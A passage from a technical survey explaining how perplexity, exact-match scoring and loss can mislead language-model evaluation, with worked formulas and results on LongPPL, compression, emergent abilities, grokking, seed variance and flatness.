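For example, suppose the model gives 999 of the 1,000 bits in β a probability of 0.999 and the flipped bit a probability of 0.001. The log-perplexity is 0.008 and the perplexity is 1.008, close to a perfect predictor's score of 1, although the model failed the task. Perplexity is a fair summary of how many bits the model got right, which was 99.9%. It is misleading only when a single wrong bit spoils the answer, as in a password or an account number.

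Veličković and colleagues tested the result with a string of zeros as α and the same string ending in a 1 as β. They used a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits, and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model prompted to copy the strings. In both models, as the strings grew, the probability of copying α mostly stayed high while the probability of copying β collapsed. The log-perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model counts badly and sometimes tried to end its answer early.

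The theorem shows that such errors exist, but not how common they are or at what length a particular model will start to make them. It applies only to a model that can copy at least one string of any length. It concerns one model on two strings, so it does not show that perplexity would rank two models wrongly. If the model samples its output at random instead of taking the most probable symbol, the result holds only while errors remain unlikely over the whole string. Training may not remove the problem, because the flipped bit's share of the training signal also shrinks as N grows.

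### Long documents and LongPPL

Developers have often cited low perplexity on long inputs as evidence that a model can use them. *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity ranked models differently from tests of finding information in a long text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Hu et al., 2024) suggested that perplexity may reflect only how well a model uses nearby text. The problem seems specific to long inputs, since *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports a strong correlation between perplexity and task performance on short texts.

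Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, trace the problem to averaging. They first tested two models on LongEval, in which a model has to find the number attached to a named line among many similar lines. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires the distant text. They varied the prompt length from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens and calculated perplexity separately for the number and for the rest of the answer. Accuracy correlated strongly with perplexity on the number but showed almost no correlation with perplexity on the rest.

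Ordinary documents do not come with the decisive tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues looked for them by shortening the context. For each token they calculated how much the distant text helps a model to predict it:

gain(xᵢ) = log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) − log p(xᵢ | the last K tokens)

A gain of 2 means the full context makes the token about 7.4 times as probable. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2, and most had a gain below 0.5.

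LongPPL, their replacement for perplexity, uses only tokens with a gain above 2 and a log-probability above −2 given the full context. The second condition removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with all the text available. If S is the set of tokens that remain and |S| is their number, then:

LongPPL = exp( −(1/|S|) · Σ_{i in S} log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Fang and colleagues calculated both scores on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, with K set to 4,096, and compared them with the models' results on three long-context tests. The ideal correlation is −1.

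| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL with graded weights | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The version with graded weights keeps every token but gives more weight to those with a larger gain. Its weak correlations suggest that the easy tokens must be excluded entirely. The cut-offs also matter. When Fang and colleagues lowered the minimum gain from 2 to 1 and left the other condition unchanged, the correlation with RULER weakened to −0.69.

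LongPPL also needs a second model to choose the tokens. Fang and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well. When a model chose its own tokens, the score no longer distinguished good long-context models from poor ones. One likely reason is that the conditions select tokens the choosing model already predicts fairly well, so the score leaves out the tokens that model fails to predict.

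Further evidence comes from training. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long books, giving extra weight to tokens that benefit from distant text. After 100 steps, one version of the model scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% with the ordinary loss. When the training text was scientific papers, both methods scored 18%, so the benefit depends on the data.

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), however, found that doubling the context made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings. This is compatible with the earlier finding if many tokens gain a little and a few gain a lot. LongPPL is unsuitable as a general replacement for perplexity. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares ways of writing out reasoning steps, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82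 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning chains were short, so there was little distant text for LongPPL to detect.

### When the more accurate model has the worse perplexity

Removing the easy tokens does not solve the second problem, which arises even when a test has only one token per answer. Consider a set of questions with two possible answers. A model chooses the correct answer on a fraction a of them and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, c. When it is right, the correct answer has probability c and costs −log c. When it is wrong, the correct answer has the remaining probability, 1 − c, and costs −log(1 − c). The average is:

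L = −a · log c − (1 − a) · log(1 − c)

A model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.80 has a log-perplexity of 0.50. A second model with an accuracy of 0.85 and a confidence of 0.99 has a log-perplexity of 0.70. The second model answers more questions correctly but has a worse log-perplexity, because each of its errors adds 4.6 nats to the total loss, compared with 1.6 for the first.

To find the accuracy a* at which a model with confidence c matches an earlier log-perplexity L₀, set L equal to L₀ and solve for a:

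a* = (L₀ + log(1 − c)) / (log(1 − c) − log c)

With L₀ = 0.50 and c = 0.99, the second model would need an accuracy of about 89.3% to match the perplexity of a model that is right 80% of the time. Veličković and colleagues plot these break-even points as iso-perplexity curves, which join all combinations of accuracy and confidence that have the same perplexity. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy also approaches 1, because the loss from a single error grows without limit.

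| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| 0.893 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.74 |
| 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 1.72 |

The last two rows show the opposite error. A model that is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident has a slightly worse perplexity than one that is right 77% of the time and 80% confident. A developer who chose checkpoints by perplexity could therefore accept a large loss of accuracy without noticing.

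Perplexity works as intended in these examples. For a given accuracy, L is lowest when c equals a, that is, when the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Someone who will use the model's probabilities, for instance to decide which answers need checking, has good reason to prefer the model in the first row, while someone who will use only the answers should prefer the second. It is a mistake to treat lower perplexity as evidence of more correct answers.

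Real models are more confident on some questions than on others, so Veličković and colleagues also checked for the effect in a training run. They trained a transformer to predict whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so perplexity was a good guide to accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, meaning that checkpoints with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident. This is a single artificial task known to be hard for transformers, but it suggests that perplexity is least reliable as a guide to accuracy when test items differ from the training data.

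### What compression can remove

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, while pruning removes some of the parameters, sometimes whole layers. Developers commonly check that the compressed model still works by measuring its perplexity on general text.

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested quantized versions of 27 models on 429 rare English words. They asked each model to write sentences that included a given word and, separately, to define it. At the strongest compression, about 2.6 bits per parameter instead of 16, the definition scores of models with fewer than 2 billion parameters fell by 20% to 67%. The same models were usually much better at including the words in sentences than at defining them. One compressed model no longer recognised "dirge" as an English word,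 yet it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

Singh and colleagues also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text for nine of the models. Compression raised perplexity by 44.7% in one model and 47.6% in another, but the first model's definition score fell by 3.6% and the second's by 43.6%. Across the nine models, larger rises in perplexity tended to accompany more damage, but no single value separated the models that had kept their definitions from those that had lost them.

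Averaging probably contributes to this. The median word on the list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of English, so it has almost no direct weight in a perplexity score on general text. In most of the small models, losses were also significantly larger for rare words than for common ones. The definition scores come from a list of accepted synonyms that omits some correct answers, but grading every definition with two language models confirmed the size of the losses.

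In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), Ye, Hazra and colleagues compare compression methods whose results are closer. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. The classification tasks include judging the sentiment of a sentence, and the numerical questions mostly require calculations from reports and tables.

| Version | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Classification score | Numerical question score |
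|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant (quantization) | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ (quantization) | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ (quantization) | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN (quantization) | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

GPTQ has a better perplexity than AWQ but averages 3.8 points lower on numerical questions, and it scores lower on all four tests in that average. Perplexity ranks the six compressed versions correctly on classification, and it orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly on numerical questions. One of the two exceptions, GPTQ against RTN, is a difference of only 0.4 points. Perplexity can therefore detect severe damage, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two versions that are both close to the original.

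The GPTQ result may partly reflect the choice of text. GPTQ adjusts the stored parameters to fit a small sample of text, and Ye and colleagues took that sample from the same Wikipedia collection on which they measured perplexity. When they used financial examples instead, GPTQ regained 3.0 of the 5.5 points it had lost on numerical questions. GPTQ may therefore have kept perplexity low by preserving what the model needs to predict Wikipedia text, at the expense of calculation. Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) had already found that pruning can seriously reduce performance on tasks that require knowledge while leaving perplexity almost unchanged.

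### Measuring perplexity token by token

If the average hides the decisive tokens, researchers can look at those tokens directly. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, do this with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in only one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They call the differing words "pivotal tokens".

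Each prompt contains both sentences and labels one as grammatical and the other as ungrammatical. A second prompt swaps the sentences, so that the labels are wrong. The model passes if its perplexity is lower on the correctly labelled prompt. Prins and colleagues then ask where the difference comes from. They define the perplexity of a single token as 1/p, where p is its probability, match up the same tokens in the two prompts, and calculate:

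share = (sum of absolute differences on pivotal tokens) / (sum of absolute differences on all tokens)

A share of 1 means only the pivotal tokens changed. If a model passes with a low share, much of the change is elsewhere in the prompt, and the model may be relying on something other than the grammatical cue.

Prins and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In a control task with nonsense words, the one real word accounted for most of the difference, as it should. The main tasks covered grammar, ambiguity, stereotypes and whether a noun can sensibly perform an action. Across these tasks, accuracy did not correlate with the share of the difference that came from the pivotal tokens. These tokens mattered more than other tokens but never accounted for the whole difference. For stereotypes, the full stops at the ends of sentences also contributed.

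A second measure averages the pivotal tokens' contributions, taking their direction into account, and subtracts the contribution of a typical token. On this measure, the pivotal tokens sometimes explained the entire difference in the ambiguity task, but they scored at most about 50% in the two tasks from BLiMP, the grammar test. The pivotal tokens could still account for the whole difference in BLiMP at that score, because each pair has two of them and their average contribution would then be only one half. The swap also changes the context of many other tokens, so even a model that uses the right cue should show some change elsewhere.

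Measuring a token's perplexity as 1/p can also let a few very improbable tokens dominate the result. Halving a token's probability from 0.002 to 0.001 raises its perplexity by 500, while a tenfold drop from 0.5 to 0.05 raises it by only 18. Prins and colleagues chose 1/p to capture sharp rises in perplexity. The method also requires researchers to know in advance which tokens should matter. That is reasonable for a reflexive pronoun but much harder for a stereotype, which may depend on the whole sentence.

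### Perplexity of text that a model writes

Researchers also use perplexity to judge a model's own writing, by having a second model score the text. A low score means the second model could easily predict the text, so repetitive text can also score well. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, wrote a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a web corpus. Its output had a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text and better than the 20.7 of output from Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters.

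A common safeguard is to check that each text uses a varied vocabulary, but the list of 400 tokens passes that check, even though the program produces the same text every time. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) found that perplexity can also err in the other direction, because it can be high for fluent prose in a complex style. In the paper's experiments on steering what models write about, the number of different words divided by the total number of words tracked fluency more closely than perplexity did. The repeated list of common tokens would still get a fairly high score on that ratio if the text stopped before the list began again, so a researcher also has to compare several outputs and read some of them.

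## How pass-or-fail scoring creates and hides thresholds

An exact-match test gives no credit to an answer with even one wrong token, so it catches errors that perplexity averages away. But it also hides gradual improvement. A model's accuracy can stay near zero for a long time while its probabilities improve steadily, and then climb steeply without any sudden change in the probabilities.

### An answer of ten tokens

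Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that errors on different tokens are independent. All ten must be right, so:

accuracy = p¹⁰

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
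| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model eliminates three of its five errors between the first and second rows and gains about 11 points of accuracy. Eliminating about two more errors by the last row adds about 80 points.

The longer the answer, the higher the per-token probability at which accuracy climbs. To reach 50% accuracy, a model needs a per-token probability of 0.50 if the answer has one token, 0.87 if it has five, 0.93 if it has ten and 0.98 if it has forty. A researcher could therefore raise the threshold by choosing longer answers, without changing the model. The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps, and so to task time horizons, which measure the length of task that a system completes half the time.

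A small test makes the rise in accuracy look even more abrupt. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions, so its progress up to that point probably won't show in its score.

### The case that emergence comes from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to question whether abilities really appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. If the loss per token falls smoothly with size, the probability of each correct token rises smoothly too, but a metric that requires many correct tokens can make that gradual rise look like a jump.

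Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy stayed low in the smaller models and then rose sharply. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. On that measure, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. They acknowledge that errors on different digits are not really independent, but accuracy still fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

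They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. In a hand-labelled list of these abilities, over 92% appeared under two metrics: exact match and multiple-choice grade, which is BIG-Bench's name for accuracy on multiple-choice questions. That percentage needs to be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use these metrics, because popular metrics would account for many of the reported cases even if they caused none.

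The image experiments are more direct evidence that a metric can create a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

These experiments do not show that every reported jump has this cause, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. They also warn that a search through so many results is likely to find a few jumps by luck. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, or about 88,000 combinations.

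### Why a smoother score does not settle the question

A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had considered the same explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they saw loss improve before accuracy as versions of Google's LaMDA grew larger. Accuracy was close to random in versions with up to 27 billion parameters. On the three tasks with written answers, loss, the smooth measure, also began to fall faster at about the size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

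Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with a reference answer. On three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under every metric. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that partial credit does not make a metric smooth. BLEU, for example, multiplies the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence can score zero no matter how many single words match.

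On multiple-choice tests, a model can assign more probability to the right option without getting better at choosing it. Suppose a model gives the text of each of four options a probability of 0.001, and a later checkpoint gives each 0.01. The loss on the right answer has fallen by 2.3 nats, but the model still has no preference for it. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on their three multiple-choice tasks. Loss fell on right and wrong options together, and accuracy rose substantially only at the model size where the two losses separated. Du and colleagues raise this objection to Xia and colleagues (2023), who reported that the perplexity of correct options improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks.

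Du and colleagues also object to the Brier score, the continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to remove the jumps from LaMDA's multiple-choice results. It is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, added up over the C options and averaged over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Consider a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 on a test where each of the four letters is correct equally often. It scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75 on every question. Its Brier score is half that of the first model, although neither model uses the question.

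A fall in the Brier score is therefore evidence of progress on such a test only once the score is below 0.75. On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues found that the Brier score fell before pre-training loss reached about 2.2 but was still no better than guessing. They suspect the same happened with LaMDA. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16 on the four tasks they plotted, and only the largest LaMDA model beat those values. Du and colleagues inferred the division from how low the plotted scores were, so this part of their reply is less certain than the worked example.

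The two groups are partly arguing about different things. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a steep rise in exact match on long answers is not evidence of a sudden change in the model. Du and colleagues show that MMLU and C-Eval still have an onset under a continuous score, although the scores then climb gradually. GSM8K and its Chinese translation give weaker evidence of an onset, because Du and colleagues scored these multi-step problems only by exact match. This scoring could have hidden small gains on each step until they were large enough to produce complete correct answers.

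### Grokking and progress inside the model

Sometimes neither accuracy nor loss on new examples shows that a model is making progress. In grokking, a model fits its training examples early but handles new ones only after much more training. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic-like tasks, and other researchers have since seen it in models learning sentence structure.

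Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned to add modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and was tested on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs.

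Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the test pairs stayed low and rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. A researcher who stopped the run after 5,000 epochs would have concluded that the model could only memorise. Measuring loss instead of accuracy would not have corrected that conclusion, because the test loss also stayed high during the delay.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished model does the sum. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles, and going past 113 leads back to the start. For each possible answer c to the sum a + b, the model calculates a score that is approximately a weighted sum of terms of this form:

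cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. The model uses five values of k, called frequencies, and the five waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Researchers confirmed this by deleting parts of the model's internal state. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

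Knowing the mechanism made it possible to look for it in earlier checkpoints, using two measures:

- Restricted loss is the model's loss after researchers delete everything except the five frequencies, so it measures how well the general method works alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss after they delete the five frequencies, so it measures how well the model does without the general method.

Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy rose. Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases, in which the model memorises the training pairs, then builds the general method, and finally loses the memorised answers. Weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the model's parameters, drives the last phase. Test accuracy jumps in this last phase, so it is a late sign that the model has learned the general method, as well as a late sign that it has started to learn it.

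According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues (2023) explain grokking as a competition between memorising and general mechanisms, which differ in efficiency under weight decay. They correctly predicted that a model could lose the general solution after reaching it, and that some models would reach it only partly.

Measures like these are hard to use as a warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so researchers can explain a jump only after it has happened. The length of the delay is also weak evidence about large language models, because Nanda and colleagues' model saw the same 3,800 or so pairs in every epoch, while 93.4% of the documents in Du and colleagues' corpus never repeated. Du and colleagues nevertheless suggest a possible connection,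 since a large model may already have learned one pattern, such as addition, while it is still far from fitting its corpus as a whole.

Some researchers look for sudden changes inside the model instead. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the objection to pass-or-fail metrics and uses continuous internal measurements, but still reports discontinuous behaviour.

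### How far above chance a score has to be

Before asking whether a jump is real, a researcher has to know whether the score has left chance at all. If c is the chance level and n the number of questions, the standard deviation of a guesser's accuracy is:

√( c · (1 − c) / n )

On a test of 200 questions with four options each, random guessing gives an average score of 25%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. About 95% of guessers will score within two standard deviations of that average, or between 19% and 31%. A score of 30% is therefore compatible with guessing.

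| Four-option questions | Highest score compatible with guessing (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 32 | 40% |
| 200 | 31% |
| 1,346 (C-Eval) | 27.3% |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 25.7% |

The first row is there because the logical arguments task, which Wei and colleagues list as emergent, has only 32 questions. The limits also assume that the researcher looks at only one result. A model that guesses every answer on twenty separate 200-question tests has a 37% chance of scoring above 31% on at least one.

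Requiring a higher score to rule out luck makes it easier to miss real learning. If passing a 200-question test requires more than 31%, a model whose true accuracy is 30% will fail about 65% of the time. Using more questions reduces both errors, because quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard deviation of the accuracy score.

In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so chance is 50%. GPT-3 scored about 55% on the development set when it saw several worked examples, but Wei and colleagues report that the result did not hold on the test set. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might explain the failure. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later scored above chance once it was scaled to 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's failure was reasonable evidence about that model, but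 not about what its design could learn.

### Training runs that split into two groups

A threshold can pass all these checks and still be specific to one training run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers that differed only in random seed, using 200 seeds for each model size. In their main task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that succeeded on the longer sums and one that mostly failed.

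A graph of performance against size usually has one run at each size, and each run is a separate random draw. This is true even when the runs share a seed number, because the same seed produces unrelated starting parameters at different sizes. The graph jumps if the larger model falls in the successful group and the smaller one in the other, and it looks smooth if both fall in the same group. On a counting task with 250 seeds, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose curve jumped and another whose curve was almost straight, although the data and settings were the same.

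Averaging over seeds produces a different problem. If a share q of the runs succeeds with an average score of s, and the rest have an average score of f, the overall average is:

average = q · s + (1 − q) · f

In a hypothetical case, successful training runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%. If 20% of runs succeed at one model size, 50% at the next and 80% at the largest, the average scores are 18%, 45% and 72%. The average passes 50% between the last two sizes, though no individual model scores near 50%. It crosses that threshold because more runs succeed, not because each model passes through a stage of partial learning.

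Zhao and colleagues' addition results had this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. On the counting task, the average was misleading. Over some ranges of width, larger models did worse on average because fewer of their runs succeeded, but the average among successful runs never fell.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of an answer, averaged over all answers, the runs still split into two groups. Exact match therefore did not create the split. There can be a real difference between models that have learned a procedure and models that have not, even if the probability of learning it changes smoothly with size.

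One change with size was sudden, however. With eight attention heads (the parts that draw information from earlier tokens) per layer, successful runs first appeared at three layers. One-layer models were perfect on the lengths used in training but never generalised to longer sums, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues interpret the smallest size at which any run succeeded as the minimum capacity for the task. Models had to be larger before most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate the required capacity.

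The same pattern occurs in language. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. With three layers, most models scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some had learned the simpler rule and scored 0%. An average of 70% could come from models that each score about 70% or from a mix of models that score 100% and 0%.

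Most of this evidence comes from small models, because training dozens of copies of a large one would cost too much. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* extends the evidence to the timing of abilities within full pre-training runs, but only for Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that success becomes more reliable as models grow, so seeds may matter more for abilities near the limit of what a model's size allows than for those it can learn easily.

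### Answer format and likely answers

The two groups that Zhao and colleagues found on MMLU had a more ordinary cause. In the experiment with partly reset Qwen models, they varied the share of MMLU-style questions in the further training of the 500-million-parameter model. When the share was 5%, most of the 80 runs scored near 0%. When it was 10%, some runs still scored near 0% while others reached 25% or more. When it was over 20%, all runs scored around chance or above.

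A score near 0% on a four-option test is too low to be guessing. The models that scored near 0% had failed to produce a valid answer letter, while those at about 25% had learned to produce one without necessarily knowing which was right. A rise from near 0% to about 25% therefore shows that a model has learned the answer format, and only scores clearly above 25% are evidence of knowledge. The models also split into two groups by their loss on MMLU answers, so a continuous score does not separate format from knowledge either. Their loss on the training text did not show this split, since it formed a single smooth group across seeds.

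Accuracy also depends on how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of them correctly when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one, although the decoding procedure is the same. With a pass mark of 30%, GPT-4 would have passed a test that used the probable messages and failed one that used the improbable messages.

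Those figures are out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, especially unusual versions of familiar ones, but it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable text. A newer model may score near 100% on both probable and improbable messages, but a researcher can establish that only by testing improbable messages and reporting accuracy on them separately.

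## Models with equal scores and different internal structure

Two models can have the same loss or accuracy even though one represents the rule behind a task and the other relies on surface cues. The difference matters when someone uses the models on unfamiliar material or trains them for a new task. Testing a model on longer sums or on questions with improbable answers can expose a shortcut, but only if the researcher thinks of the right test.

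### Models at the lowest possible loss

On ordinary text, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so two models with equal loss may both have much left to learn. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, avoided this problem by generating text from a random grammar that builds each sentence as a tree, a hidden Markov model (which moves between hidden states and emits a word from each), and OPT (a family of language models, which they restricted to 2,000 common tokens). Since they knew the true probability of every word, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for the grammar, 3.758 for the hidden Markov model and 1.865 for OPT.

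A model's loss on such text has two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + average divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones

No model can have a loss lower than the entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right, a condition Liu and colleagues call the saturation regime. All models in this regime have the same loss, and further training cannot improve their predictions.

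The models learned to fill in a hidden word instead of predicting the next one. Liu and colleagues tested how useful the models' internal states were for other tasks by either fine-tuning the whole model or training a linear classifier on its frozen states. On the grammar text, for example, the classifier had to identify the grammatical category at a given position in a sentence's tree.

Accuracy on these tasks kept rising after the loss had levelled off. Larger models also outperformed smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% in linear-classifier accuracy on the three kinds of text. To separate the effect of training from that of size, Liu and colleagues trained a 235-million-parameter model twice, once normally and once with an extra objective designed to harm performance on later tasks without changing the loss.

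| Model, on the grammar text | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose internal state is the list of correct probabilities for the hidden word. Liu and colleagues tested it without building it by calculating those probabilities and training the classifier on them directly. The table has the lowest loss but the worst accuracy, so the small gap between the trained models' loss and the minimum cannot explain the differences in accuracy. The sentence's tree determines the probabilities, but a linear classifier recovers the tree less easily from them than from the internal state of a normally trained transformer.

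Reaching the minimum loss is therefore not evidence that a model's representations have stopped improving. It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary language models, because Liu and colleagues considered it computationally infeasible to reach the saturation regime on large real-world corpora.

### Flatness as an explanation

Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. If someone adds an independent random change with variance σ² to each parameter of a model at its minimum loss, the average rise in loss is approximately:

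(σ² / 2) · Tr(H)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Its trace, Tr(H), is the sum of its diagonal entries and is smaller at a flatter minimum.

Training keeps moving the parameters even after the loss reaches its minimum. Each update uses a random sample of text, and even a model with perfect probabilities cannot predict individual words with certainty, so the updates do not shrink to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that, when the learning rate is very small, these random movements carry the model towards flatter solutions with the same loss. The proof assumes that the minimum-loss solutions form a smooth connected surface. It also applies to plain stochastic gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a different algorithm.

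A toy language of matching brackets illustrates why a flatter solution might be more useful. A model can fill in a missing bracket by using two neurons to count how many more brackets open than close, or by combining many random features whose contributions largely cancel. Both methods predict the bracket perfectly, but the cancellation makes the random-feature solution less flat. Liu and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the flattest solution also transfers to counting the surplus in strings whose brackets do not match.

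Their measurements fit this account. On a third grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarially trained model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among models above 9 million parameters with nearly equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

O'Neill and colleagues looked for the same relation in fine-tuned models and mostly did not find it. They estimated flatness for 224 of their Qwen and Llama models. At matched loss, flatness did not reliably predict which models gave better answers on the customer tasks, and for fully fine-tuned Llama models the overall correlation had the wrong sign. In pairs of models with losses within 0.01 nats of each other, the flatter model did better in 57% to 77% of cases, depending on the group, so there may be a weak effect.

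Model size is a possible confounder. Across nine models before fine-tuning, O'Neill and colleagues found a correlation of −0.90 between the trace and answer quality, but only about −0.15 after they controlled for size. This weakens the evidence from Liu and colleagues' comparison of large and small models, but not from their adversarial comparison, in which both models were the same size.

O'Neill and colleagues also note that their main test measured performance on the task the models were trained on, while Liu and colleagues' claim is about transfer to other tasks. On a general test of instruction following, flatter models did better. The rank correlation with score was −0.71 for trace and −0.36 for loss, but this comparison included only eight checkpoints. The evidence that models with equal loss can differ in useful ways is therefore stronger than the evidence that flatness causes those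 differences.

### Perplexity and syntax

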